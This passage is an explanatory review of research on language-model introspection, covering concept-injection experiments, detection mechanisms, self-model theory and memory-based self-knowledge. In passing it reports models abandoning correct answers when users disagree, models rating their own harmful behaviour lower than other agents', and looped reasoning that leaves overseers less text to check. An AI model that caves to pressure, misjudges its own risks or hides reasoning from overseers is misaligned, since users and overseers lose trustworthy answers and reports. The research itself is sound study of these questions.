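People also give sincere explanations that are wrong, which psychologists call confabulation. In a 1977 review, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. No one mentioned the stockings' position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

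Nisbett and Wilson also cited studies in which outsiders explained the participants' behavior from a description of the situation. The outsiders gave much the same explanations as the participants, including the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behavior with common theories about why people act as they do. These studies resemble the comparison of a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it, except that the participants had no advantage over the outsiders.

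A model's account of how it wrote a poem may similarly come from human descriptions of writing. Lindsey notes that models can also misdescribe how they do calculations. Unlike the shoppers, who had compared the stockings, Gemini described reading aloud, which it hadn't done.

Nisbett and Wilson questioned how well people know the causes of their judgments and behavior, but did not deny that people know a great deal about their current thoughts and feelings. A person can correctly report thinking about the sea without knowing what brought it to mind. Similarly, a model that can't explain its answers might still be able to report which concept is active in its residual stream.

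## Experiments that change a model's internal state and ask it to report

Researchers can check a model's report about its residual stream only if they know which concept is active there. In concept injection, they choose a concept, add a vector that represents it to the residual stream, and ask the model about its internal state. The text is the same with and without the injection, so any consistent difference in the model's answers must come from the changed state.

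### Making and injecting a concept vector

Lindsey makes a vector for "bread" in three steps:

1. He gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread." and records the residual stream at one layer, at the last token before the reply.
2. He does the same with many other words and averages the results.
3. He subtracts the average from the recording for "bread".

To inject the concept, software adds the vector v to the residual stream h at the same layer while the model processes a different text:

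h ← h + αv, where v = h(bread) − average h(other words)

The number α sets the strength of the injection. Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, with h(bread) = (3, 5) and an average of (2, 1). Then v would be (1, 4), and an injection with α = 2 would change a state of (4, 0) to (6, 8).

In the main test, researchers tell the model in the prompt that they can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so in half of the trials. They then ask whether the model detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues throughout the reply.

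An injected vector also makes the model more likely to write about the concept it represents, so the order of the reply matters. When injected with the vector for "amphitheaters", Claude Opus 4.1 first denied detecting anything, then described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought. By then, anyone reading the reply could have spotted the odd word. Lindsey therefore counts a reply as a success only if it is coherent, reports the injection before mentioning the concept, and names the concept correctly.

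The initial "yes" is the most informative part of a reply, because a vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely but has no obvious connection to the idea of receiving an injection.

### Detecting an injected thought

Lindsey tested nine Claude models with 50 random words. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. The released models gave no false positives in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. He ran the tests before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they don't show how later models would do.

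Weak injections often had no visible effect, while strong ones made the model write about the injected concept instead of answering. With a strong "vegetables" vector, for example, it wrote "fruits and vegetables are good for me." At intermediate strengths, the model sometimes reported no injection but mentioned the injected concept. With the "ocean" vector, it wrote that it detected nothing and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

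Lindsey tested whether injections simply make a model more likely to say yes by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answered no. "Yes" answers did not become more common. The model might also claim to detect a thought because doing so gives it an opportunity to talk about the injected concept. When the prompt invited it to discuss any concept after answering no, Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

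Opus 4.1 seemed to notice injected concepts far less often when the prompt didn't explain the experiment. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it answered "yes" 42% of the time with an injection and 20% without one, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

### Thoughts, text and forced replies

An injection might also make the model act as if the word had been in the prompt. To test this, Lindsey injected a vector only at the tokens of an unrelated sentence. He then asked the model either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence. All the models he tested could often do both, well above chance, so the injection had not overwritten the sentence. The two Opus models did best.

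He does not find this result very surprising. Early layers stay close to the text and later ones hold more abstract information, so the models could simply use different attention heads for the two questions. The result also depended on the wording, since the Opus models did much worse without the instruction "Answer immediately".

Another experiment tested whether a model can recognize words it did not choose. Developers can write part of a model's reply in advance, which they call prefilling. Lindsey asked a model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, but prefilled the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say that word, it usually said it was an accident.

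Injecting the "bread" vector at the tokens of the sentence before the forced reply made Opus 4.1 more likely to claim the word as its own and make up a reason for it. The effect depended on the vector matching the forced word. Injecting "bread" only after the forced reply had no similar effect.

A model could judge whether "bread" was its own word by working out from the text what it would have said. The injection leaves the text unchanged, so the different answers show that the model also uses states it computed before the reply. Its claim to have meant "bread" is still false, so the experiment shows that the report depends on an earlier state, but not that it is accurate. The injection worked best slightly past the middle of the network. Injecting at the layer that worked best for the other two tests had no effect here, which suggests a different mechanism.

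Studies of whether models can recognize longer texts as their own have had mixed results. Lindsey cites Panickssery and colleagues, who found that models have some ability to do this and become very good at it after finetuning. Davidson and colleagues found no consistent ability, because the models chose the answer they thought was best. Models can recognize their own style from the text alone, so success in these studies doesn't require using an earlier internal state, which is what the forced-reply experiment tests for.

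### Control on request

Lindsey also asked models to copy a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". He measured how closely the residual stream aligned with that word's vector. In every model, the match was stronger when the model was told to think about the word than when it was told not to. In most models, even when told not to, the match was stronger than for other unrelated words. Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern in the J-space.

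Promising the model a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as directly telling it to. Sentences that only mentioned the word, such as "I often think about aquariums", produced much smaller differences or none. In newer models, the word's representation faded to the ordinary level by the last layer, so it had little effect on what the models wrote.

This kind of control may not involve introspection. Attention carries some information from the word "aquariums" to every later token, and an instruction to think about aquariums may mark the word as worth more attention. Lindsey suggests that models learned this to handle requests to talk about a topic.

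He cautions that each experiment used only one or a few prompts, and that the vectors may mean something to the model besides the intended concept. Injection is also unlike anything models encounter in training or ordinary use. Even when a reply is successful, the experiment confirms only that the model detected the injection and named the concept. When a model adds that the thought feels "overly intense", it may be making this up.

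### A default answer of "no"

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) investigates the mechanism behind the initial "yes", mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers. Across 500 concepts injected at layer 37, the model reported an injection in about 39% of trials, whether or not it named the right concept, and gave no false positives.

The researchers first tested whether all the detected vectors push the model along a single direction that favors "yes". If so, injecting a vector might produce a "yes", but injecting its opposite could not. They took pairs of well-detected concepts, subtracted one vector from the other, and injected the difference in both directions. Both injections led to detection in 23.3% of pairs, so a single direction can't be the whole explanation.

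To look inside the MLPs, the team used transcoders, separately trained networks that imitate an MLP and split its activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. They describe the following mechanism:

1. The injected vector activates "evidence carrier" features in the layers just after the injection. Some are related to the concept, such as geological terms for "granite", while others respond to things like exclamations.
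2. These features suppress "gate" features in later layers. Without an injection, the gates are active and promote the answer "no".
3. If the gates are suppressed enough, the model can answer "yes".
4. Largely separate mechanisms in later layers supply the name of the concept.

A simple example shows how this can detect pushes in opposite directions. Let x be the size of a push, positive in one direction and negative in the other. One evidence feature has the value 2x when x is positive, another has the value −2x when x is negative, and each is 0 otherwise. If the gate starts at 10 and the evidence features' values are subtracted from it, its value is 10 − 2|x|. A push of 4 in either direction lowers it to 2. The gates in Gemma are similarly most active when there is no injection and less active when there is one in either direction.

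When Macar and colleagues reset the top gate features to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from runs with an injection into runs without one, the model reported an injection in up to 25.1% of trials. Hundreds of thousands of features carry the evidence, and no small group of them was essential. Removing all the evidence features for the main gate roughly doubled its activity.

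### How training affects detection

A base model, which has learned only to continue text, can't do this task. The base version of Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues traced when the ability appears in training using OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have published versions from each stage. Supervised finetuning, in which a model imitates good answers, did not help. The ability appeared with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favor the better one.

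The team then trained the supervised version themselves in several ways. The table shows the detection rate minus the false positive rate, in percentage points. A negative number means the model reported injections more often when there were none than when there were.

| Additional training | Difference |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| Preference pairs (standard DPO) | +14.4 |
| Preference pairs, shuffled | +0.6 |
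| Preference pairs, reversed | −21.8 |
| Imitating only the preferred answers | −13.5 |

Pairs from any one subject area were enough to produce a positive difference, so the comparison between better and worse answers seems to matter more than the topic. The study doesn't explain why this comparison creates the gates.

Later training also seems to hide some of this ability. Chat models learn to refuse some requests and often to deny having thoughts. At half the usual injection strength, Gemma detected 10.8% of injections. After Macar and colleagues removed the direction in its residual stream that drives refusals, it detected 63.8%, and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%.

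They also trained a single bias vector and added it in every trial. On 100 concepts not used in training, it raised detection by 74.7 percentage points and detection with the correct name by 54.7 points, with no false positives. Because the vector is the same in every trial, it can't by itself distinguish trials with an injection from those without one, so the network must already compute something that separates them. With the vector added, however, the main gate mattered less and later features mattered more, so the model may have relied on a partly different mechanism.

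This is better evidence that a model already has the ability than finetuning it on the whole task would be. Macar and colleagues cite Rivera and Africa, whose finetuned models detected up to 95.5% of injections. Singh and colleagues caution that such finetuning may create a new mechanism for the task.

### Detection without identification

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that models can detect a change to their internal state without identifying the injected concept. They tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B with 821 concepts. At the best layers, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of its coherent replies and Llama in 31.7%. Their highest rates of correctly naming the concept were only 13.9% and 12.9%.

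The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The other wrong guesses also tended to be concrete, pleasant words. If the models had partial access to the concept, we would expect more near misses, such as "river" for "ocean".

Three further experiments with these models suggest that detection and naming work separately:

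- The model's "Ok." before the question was replaced with the injected word, such as "Bread." At one layer, this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6.1% to 23.8%. Detection never rose by more than 11.4 points.
- The injection stopped at the end of the prompt. Qwen's detection rate hardly changed, but for injections in the later layers it mentioned the concept much less often.
- The position of each guess in the reply was recorded. Qwen's wrong guesses came after about 12 words, while correct ones came later, after about 43 words for injections at layer 35.

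Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model first detects an anomaly and then guesses the concept. The continuing injection sometimes pushes the reply towards the right word before the model settles on "apple". Their conclusion fits the mechanism in Gemma, where different concepts activate different evidence features but suppress the same gates. The gates could then signal an anomaly without identifying the concept.

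Their controls also show that some of the "yes" answers don't come from detecting an injection. At many layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a layer and strength where it was much less likely to say this about another model, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands. In 16.3% of coherent replies, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At these better settings, it still said yes more often when asked about its own injected thoughts than when asked these control questions. Unrelated questions, such as whether 1 + 1 = 3, are too easy a control because they don't resemble the injection prompt.

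### A prompt that imitates an injection

Every trial with an injection also puts the model in an unusual state. To separate the effect of the injection from that of the unusual state, Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial, which they call the "gaslight" condition. They told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept, but they did not change its activations.

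Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B behaved much like Claude on the ordinary trials when they could choose only "injection" or "no injection", but they also often classified the obsession prompt as an injection. The researchers then added a third option for manipulation through the text. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly chose "no intervention". Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced Claude's results with two options but also failed with three.

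These models' reports therefore don't specifically track changes to their activations. The models may still monitor their states, however. The obsession prompt probably activates the concept, so a model that reports an unusual thought may be right about its state and wrong only about the cause. Singh and colleagues accept that a model might genuinely monitor its states without being able to identify where a thought came from.

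The failure with three options is also hard to interpret, because the obsession prompt is in the context window. A model could identify it as text manipulation just by reading it, without introspection. Its failure suggests that it had trouble with the task or favored one answer.

Odd text does not always lead a model to falsely report an injection. When Lederman and Mahowald replaced "Ok." with an unrelated word such as "Bread." and injected nothing, neither of their models reported an injection. However, the obsession prompt is a much stronger push toward a false report, and it was tested on different models.

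### Reading earlier states through the cache

In the standard test, the injection is still active when the model answers, so the model can answer without using an earlier state. Other experiments change the residual stream only at earlier tokens, so the change can affect the answer only through the key-value cache. The forced-reply experiment works this way, as does a study by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues that applied the injection only during the first turn of a conversation. Macar and colleagues report that the detection rate in that study was 0.3% by default and 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work.

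These caches are an exception to the rule that the text and the weights determine everything in the cache. Deleting the cache and rebuilding it from the text would remove the injection, and a model that had reported "bread" as its own word should go back to reporting that it was not.

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traces the signal from an earlier position to the answer. The prompt contains ten labeled tokens. The researchers inject a concept at one of them or at none, and the model has to give the label of the affected token or answer "none". They look only at the model's scores for its first output token, so the model can't use its own reply as a clue and no judge has to interpret the answer. A simple bias towards "yes" also wouldn't help the model pick the right position.

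Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The table shows average accuracy over six sets of labels.

| Model | Correct position after an injection | "None" without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

These rates are not typical of all concepts, because the team tested 100 concepts drawn from the 300 that each model had located best in earlier trials. The models also made more false reports than in the yes-or-no experiments. False-report rates ranged from 11% for Qwen to 37% for Llama. Accuracy was below chance with random vectors of the same size, so the size of the disturbance doesn't explain the result.

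The answer depends on two groups of attention heads. Gate heads in the middle layers influence whether the model reports a position, and one or two router heads in a later layer help select which position it reports. To separate these roles, Zou and colleagues started from a run without an injection. They copied in the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the position from the router heads' run in about 38–40% of trials and the position from the gate heads' run in 3–5%. When the researchers reset the gate heads' outputs to their values without an injection, the router heads' signal could not fully restore the reports.

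After an injection, the router heads at the last position in the prompt attend more to the token immediately after the injected one, and not mainly to the injected token. Some information about the change has therefore moved one position to the right, where it is stored in the keys and values of higher layers. Redirecting the router heads to the token after a different candidate often made the model name that candidate, although this worked less well in Gemma.

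Some concepts are also easier for the gate heads to detect. For the concepts that models located best, the main change in the keys was only 8–22% larger than for poorly located ones, but it matched the heads' queries 20–80% more strongly. A large change can go unreported if it matches those queries poorly.

Macar and colleagues found no single attention head that mattered much in Gemma 3 27B, and the largest effect came from the MLP at layer 45. Their result may differ from that of Zou and colleagues because the tasks differ. Locating an injection at an earlier token requires attention to bring the information forward, whereas in the yes-or-no test the injection can also act directly at the position where the model answers. The methods also differ, since Zou and colleagues studied the models' own attention heads and did not analyze how the MLPs process the signal. They also point out that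 transcoders are approximations and may not match the original network exactly.

### Is detecting an anomaly introspection?

Singh and colleagues argue that a general sensitivity to unusual states could explain the reports, even if the model doesn't represent those states as its own. Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an internal change can count as introspective access under Lindsey's criteria. Lederman and Mahowald also count such detection as introspection. They compare it to Nisbett and Wilson's view, as they read it, that people can tell something has happened in their minds and then make up an account of what it was.

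The experiments rule out the simplest version of the threshold rule, in which a model reports tampering whenever a vector is long enough. Random vectors work much less well than concept vectors of the same length, and Macar and colleagues found that length doesn't explain which concepts Gemma detects. The models respond to the direction of the change and, at least in the forced-reply test, to how well the change fits the context.

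The dispute is therefore mainly about what the detector represents. On some trials, the reports are accurate about the presence of an injection, depend on the internal state, and contain information that a reader of the text alone would not have. Such reports satisfy Comșa and Shanahan's lightweight definition and the first three of Lindsey's criteria. Lindsey's fourth criterion and the second-order requirement of Singh and colleagues need evidence that the model represents its own state as a state.

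The forced-reply experiment comes closest to providing it, because the model compares an earlier state with a word in the text and uses the result to decide whether the word was its own. But the comparison could be an ordinary check of whether a word was likely, which is useful for predicting text. The gate features in Gemma are even weaker evidence, because many of them respond to words in or just before negative answers to questions, so they may represent only a tendency to say no.

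## What a self-model is and when it is recursive

A self-model is a system's representation of its own states or dispositions that it uses to predict or control itself. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (Tomaszewski, 2026) gives an example from robotics. In 2006, Bongard and colleagues described a robot that inferred the structure of its own body by moving and sensing the results, then used this model to recover when its structure changed.

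A model also needs more than a single reading. It has to represent how several states depend on one another, or on circumstances. Four things resemble a self-model but can exist without one:

- A stored self-description: a chatbot may state how many layers it has because the number was in its training data, although nothing else it does depends on that fact. If it knows that it is bad at long multiplication and therefore uses a calculator, the description has become part of a self-model.
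- A prediction of one's own output: finetuned models that predict a letter of their own answer may simply compute the answer and extract the letter.
- A monitor of one state: a low-battery warning tracks a phone's charge, but can't predict how long the phone would last with the screen off.
- A rule that changes one's own weights: the delta rule changes a network's memory at every token without representing the memory or the change.

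Tomaszewski built a system that learns a self-model by experiment. It disables or replaces parts of a small network, records how performance changes, and trains a predictor on the results. The predictor's average error on untried changes fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148 when the number of experiments on pairs of parts rose from 4 to 56. In a separate test, shuffling the results among the experiments raised the error from 0.0138 to 0.0740.

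Using the predictions to choose a change also reduced the average shortfall from the best choice to 0.26 on a normalized scale, compared with 0.38 when choosing at random. But this was not significantly better than using the recorded results directly. The predictor also did not reliably identify parts that work only in combination.

### Levels of self-representation

A self-model is recursive if it also represents itself, at least in part.

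| Level | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A state | The answer "1848" |
| 1 | A representation of that state | "This answer has an 80% chance of being right" |
| 2 | A representation of that representation | "My confidence about dates is usually 15 points too high" |

If the model uses level 2 to lower its confidence to 65%, it has a recursive self-model. The second-order representation that Singh and colleagues require for introspection is at level 1, so a model could meet their standard without a recursive self-model. Tomaszewski's predictor is also at level 1, because it represents the network's parts but not its own errors.

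A correct adjustment isn't enough to show level 2, because a fixed rule that subtracts 15 points would produce the same number. A better test would make the confidence estimates more accurate and check whether the correction shrinks to match.

### The regress objection

One objection is that a complete self-model must be infinite. The model is part of the system, so it has to contain a model of itself, which has to contain another, and so on. Limited storage also seems to rule out a complete self-model. If one part of an n-bit system holds a separate copy of every bit, that part needs all n bits and leaves none for the rest.

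The objection doesn't apply to partial self-models. In the example above, level 2 could consist of a single number, the 15 points. Even a complete self-description can be finite, because a program can use one piece of text in two ways. This one-line Python program prints its own code:

`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

1. The first statement stores a template of the whole program, with `%r` marking the place where the template itself belongs.
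2. The expression `c % c` inserts the template, in quotation marks, at that place. It also turns `%%` into `%`.
3. The result is the complete program, which `print` displays.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) compares this to the self-reproducing machine that John von Neumann began to design in the late 1940s. The machine follows the instructions on a tape to build a new machine and copies the tape without interpreting it.

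Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem of 1938 generalizes the idea. For every computable rule f that turns one program into another, some program e behaves exactly like f(e). As *Fixed-point tile sets and their applications* (2009) explains, this means that we can write a program as if it already had its own full text. The proof, which *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* gives in more formal terms, is short:

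1. For any program x, let D(x) be a program that runs x on x's own text, applies f to the result, and runs the program this produces.
2. Constructing D(x) from x is a mechanical task, so some program d can do it.
3. Let e be D(d). When e runs, it first runs d on d's own text. The result is D(d), which is e.
4. It then applies f to e and runs f(e).

If f turns any program x into one that prints x, then e prints its own code. According to *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013), Kleene had in essence constructed a self-reproducing program before anyone had built a computer.

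The theorem shows that such programs exist but, as Zhang and colleagues note, not that any language model is one. A transformer's layers compute with the weights but have no operation that reads them as data. The weights are also too large to supply as text. Those of Llama 3.1 8B take up about 40,000 times as much space as the text that fills its 131,072-token context window.

### Why a running self-model must simplify

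A program can simulate itself from its own description, but a step-by-step simulation always lags behind the run that contains it. Zhang and colleagues use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that simulates itself for at most T steps, which Nigel Cutland called "introspection". If each simulated step takes ten real ones, the program will have simulated only its first 1,000 steps after running for 10,000.

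We can predict what some programs will print without running them, such as one that prints the same word a million times, but no shortcut works for every program. Suppose a forecaster could always predict correctly whether a program will print 0 or 1. By Kleene's theorem, we could write a program that gives its own text to the forecaster and then prints the digit the forecaster didn't predict, so the forecast would be wrong.

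A self-model that has to stay ahead of the system must therefore leave out detail, cover only part of the system, or sometimes be wrong. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, for example, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer together with a small network that predicts the transformer's next final-layer state from its current one and the next token. The small network can draft several tokens ahead by applying its predictions repeatedly, and the transformer then checks them in parallel, which made text generation up to 3.3 times as fast. They present the method as a way to learn a compact model of the world, but the small network also works as a simplified model of the transformer.

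### Recurrence and looped transformers

Recurrence means feeding a result back into the process that produced it, as in xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ). A self-model is recursive because of what it represents, and it doesn't need such a loop. A running average is recurrent but represents nothing about itself. In a network without loops, layer 20 could represent a state from layer 10, and layer 30 could represent layer 20's representation of that state.

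Zhou and Lu's looped transformers run the same block of layers several times for each token. Each pass has its own key-value cache, which only the same pass at later positions can read.

In an ordinary three-layer model, the final state at position 1, h(3,1), can affect later positions only through the choice of token. Suppose a looped model runs the same three layers twice. The state after the first pass enters layer 1 again, which computes a key and a value from it. Position 2 can read these during its own second pass, and all three layers can still process the result.

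An ordinary six-layer model has the same path, but its fourth layer has different weights from its first. In a looped model, the same weights process early and late states. A circuit that represents a state in the first pass could therefore represent its own output in the second, which would be level 2. The model would still have to learn to do this.

The final pass has the same limitation as the top layer of an ordinary transformer. The separate caches also prevent the first pass at position 2 from reading what the second pass computed at position 1.

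Zhou and Lu prove that a looped transformer can do the work of several reasoning tokens for each token it writes. They haven't tested this experimentally, and suspect that ordinary training may not teach it, because the hidden steps receive no direct supervision. If a model did learn it, more of its reasoning would stay internal, so it would have more to report about itself while readers had less text to check those reports against.

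### Weights that change themselves

In 1993, Schmidhuber proposed removing the division between fast weights and the slow weights that control them. Kazuki Irie and colleagues published a modern version in 2022, the self-referential weight matrix. A single matrix W turns each input into an output, a query q, a key k and a step size β, and then changes itself. Leaving out some normalization, the update is

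W ← W + β(Wq − Wk)kᵀ

If β is 1 and k has length 1, the new matrix gives the same output for k that the old one gave for q. The change also affects the queries, keys and step sizes that W produces next, so the matrix changes how it learns.

This kind of self-reference doesn't require self-representation. The update rule works even if no part of W represents W or predicts how it will change, though training might produce such a representation. The same is true of Hope's self-modifying module.

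### What a self-model is for

According to the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention. It uses this model to predict and control attention, much as it uses a model of the body to control movement. Graziano also proposes that modeling our own attention helps us model other people's, and so predict what they will do.

Higher-order theories focus on representations of mental states in general. On David Rosenthal's version, a mental state is conscious when the person has a suitable thought about being in it. That thought doesn't have to be conscious, so it doesn't need a further thought about it, which avoids a regress. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026), a commentary on the J-space research, connects both theories to practical abilities such as detecting one's own errors and knowing what one doesn't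 know.

Singh and colleagues also mention Peter Carruthers's rival view that people learn about their own minds through the same kind of inference they use to understand others. If he is right, accurate self-reports don't require a separate mechanism for inspecting one's own states.

### Networks trained to predict themselves

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained small networks to recognize digits, classify photographs or judge the sentiment of film reviews. Some of the networks also had to predict their own hidden activations. Their training minimized

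L = w₁ · (task error) + w₂ · average of (âᵢ − aᵢ)²

where aᵢ is an activation, âᵢ is the network's prediction of it, and w₁ and w₂ set the importance of the two goals.

Self-prediction made the networks simpler on all three tasks. The weights in the final layer were less spread out, and an estimate of the effective number of parameters fell. Accuracy usually changed little, though it rose slightly on the film reviews. On the digit task, networks of the two smallest sizes learned poorly when self-prediction was weighted most heavily.

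The networks may have become more predictable by shrinking their activations, without modeling themselves. If a network predicts 1.5 for an activation of 2, the squared error is 0.25. If both numbers shrink to a tenth of their size, the error falls to 0.0025, although the prediction is still 25% too low. A reader raised this possibility in response to *Self-prediction acts as an emergent regularizer*, the team's post about the experiment, and suggested comparing self-prediction with a simple penalty on large activations. The team agreed to try this but had no result when they replied.

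A layer that reads the activations directly could also predict them perfectly by copying them. The team says the weights moved toward copying but didn't reach it. The networks didn't use their predictions for anything, and the researchers removed the prediction outputs before measuring complexity. The experiment shows that self-prediction can change a network, but not that the network gained a self-model it could use.

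Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested a related idea by training image classifiers with transformer attention. Some classifiers had an added module, the schema, that learned to predict the classifier's own attention. A second network then had to tell a classifier's real attention scores from shuffled ones. The table shows the second network's accuracy, where chance is 50%.

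| | Judge has a schema | Judge has no schema |
|---|---|---|
| Judged network has a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Judged network has no schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

An attention schema made a network's attention much easier for other networks to recognize, and made the network somewhat better at judging another network's attention. In a joint coloring task, pairs of networks with schemas earned an average reward of 2.04, compared with 1.76 for pairs without them. The schemas didn't improve image classification.

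However, the schema module also switches off some of the network's attention scores, which the ordinary networks can't do. The resulting patterns are sparser and so may be easier to recognize. Farrell and colleagues showed that the added complexity didn't help the networks learn a new image task, but they didn't test a module that switches off scores without predicting attention. That comparison would show how much of the benefit comes from self-prediction.

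Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, control a transformer's attention using a compressed representation of that attention. Their module matches the attention scores to entries in a learned codebook, reconstructs the scores from those entries, and adds the result to the original scores. They report more accurate classification and faster learning. The module comes closer to a self-model that the network uses, although the extra processing could help even if the codebook entries don't work as a model of attention.

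## Whether added memory would produce a recursive self-model

During training, a network can learn from its mistakes in predicting itself, but an ordinary model's weights stop changing once training ends. Memory might seem to make up for this, because an agent could record what it expected of itself and compare this with what it then did. Van Duijn and colleagues list identity among the reasons why agents need memory. A stronger claim is that memory would give a system a recursive self-model:

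1. A recursive self-model needs representations of the system's own states.
2. Later processing must be able to use these representations, and the system must represent some of them in turn.
3. Experience must correct them.
4. Persistent memory provides both the access and the correction.
5. Therefore, persistent memory produces a recursive self-model.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if all four premises are true, because a recursive self-model needs more than access and correction. Something must also form the representations, and the network must learn to represent those representations.

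### Where the premises fall short

Memory keeps whatever the software or the model stores, but it doesn't create representations of the system's states. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* cites two surveys that found the stored content is mostly raw or lightly processed text. For example, a log may show that an agent picked the wrong tool, but not how close it came to picking another.

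Within a conversation, a model can use its earlier states without persistent memory because the key-value cache makes them available to later positions. This is how models located a concept injected at an earlier token. Persistent memory extends this access to later sessions, but only for what it stores.

A self-model does not always need new experience, because a network that never changes could keep an accurate one that it learned in training. The self-model needs correction if it is wrong or if the system changes.

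Stored experience can also make a self-model worse. Suppose an agent fails at a spreadsheet task because a server is down, and records in memory that it is bad at spreadsheets. It then passes all such work to another agent, so it never collects evidence against that record. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) studies a similar problem, in which a model saves a lesson from a run whose outcome was due to chance, and a later session reads it.

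Deleting a bad note may not undo its effects. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) points out that deletion leaves unchanged the records that a lesson influenced and any later lessons based on those records. The paper's alternative, Anti-Persistence, keeps the records but writes temporary guidance for each task, and it reportedly achieved a higher overall success rate on held-out tasks at a lower average cost. An agent might likewise do better by working out its strengths from its records each time than by keeping a fixed description of itself.

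Text can still support a modest recursive self-model, such as a note that the agent's confidence about dates is 15 points too high. The agent could work this out from a log of 200 answers about dates in which its confidence averaged 80% but only 130 answers (65%) were right. It could then lower its confidence in later answers about dates.

The software has to log the original confidence as well as the adjusted one. If it logs only the adjusted figure, the next 200 answers will show no gap between confidence and accuracy. The agent may then delete the note, and its overconfidence will return.

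### A log that anyone can read

The main objection is that a memory containing only text lets a system know itself only as an outside reader would. If a log shows that an agent often gives in when users object, the agent can predict that it will do so again, but another model can make the same prediction by reading the log.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this with 12 models and nine sets of behavioral tests. One set measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user disagrees, separately for each academic subject. The researchers asked models to predict such rates and calculated the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

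| Information provided | Model's prediction about itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 when asked about AI agents in general |
| The model's measured rates in other situations | 0.19 | 0.28 for an outside model with the same record |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 when asked about AI agents in general |

The record helped, but it helped the outside model at least as much. That model, Claude Sonnet 4, might have been better at reading such records, so Blandfort and Pawar had six models each read all six models' records. The average correlation was 0.24 when a model read its own record and 0.25 when it read another's.

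These results would mean little if all models behaved alike, since there would be nothing specific to each model to know. The researchers estimated the share of reliable variation that is specific to a model as

1 − (r / c)²

where r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of other models' rates, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.8, the share is 0.44. It ranged from about 0.04 on a test of which subjects models find hard to about 0.97 on tests of whether agents follow policies.

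Results were mixed on two sets of agent tests with a large model-specific share. Given the same record, models predicting themselves scored 0.15 on one set, compared with −0.12 for the outside model, but 0.01 on the other, compared with 0.22. The overall averages therefore don't rule out an advantage for self-prediction on particular kinds of behavior.

Models given only a description of the situation consistently estimated lower rates of harmful behavior for themselves than for AI agents in general, by about 15 percentage points.

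The objection is weaker for a complete transcript than for a summary, because only a model with the original weights can use the transcript to rebuild the earlier keys and values. The transcript could therefore give that model information about its own past states that other readers lack. Blandfort and Pawar's records contained measured rates, not transcripts, so their experiment didn't test this.

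One reply to the objection is that people also learn about themselves by observing their own behavior, as Carruthers's theory and Nisbett and Wilson's experiments suggest. Singh and colleagues mention another indirect route, described by the philosopher Alex Byrne. We can find out whether we believe something by considering whether it is true, without examining the belief.

The reply succeeds for self-models but not for introspection. If an agent reads in its log that it gives in too easily, and then rechecks its answers before conceding, it is using the log to control itself. An outside reader may know the same fact, but the agent can apply it while deciding. But people also know what they are currently thinking and feeling, and a log of behavior doesn't provide that knowledge.

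### Self-knowledge from training

Models can also learn about themselves without a log. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues finetuned models on examples of risky or cautious choices. The models could then report which tendency they had, although the examples didn't state it and weren't in the context window.

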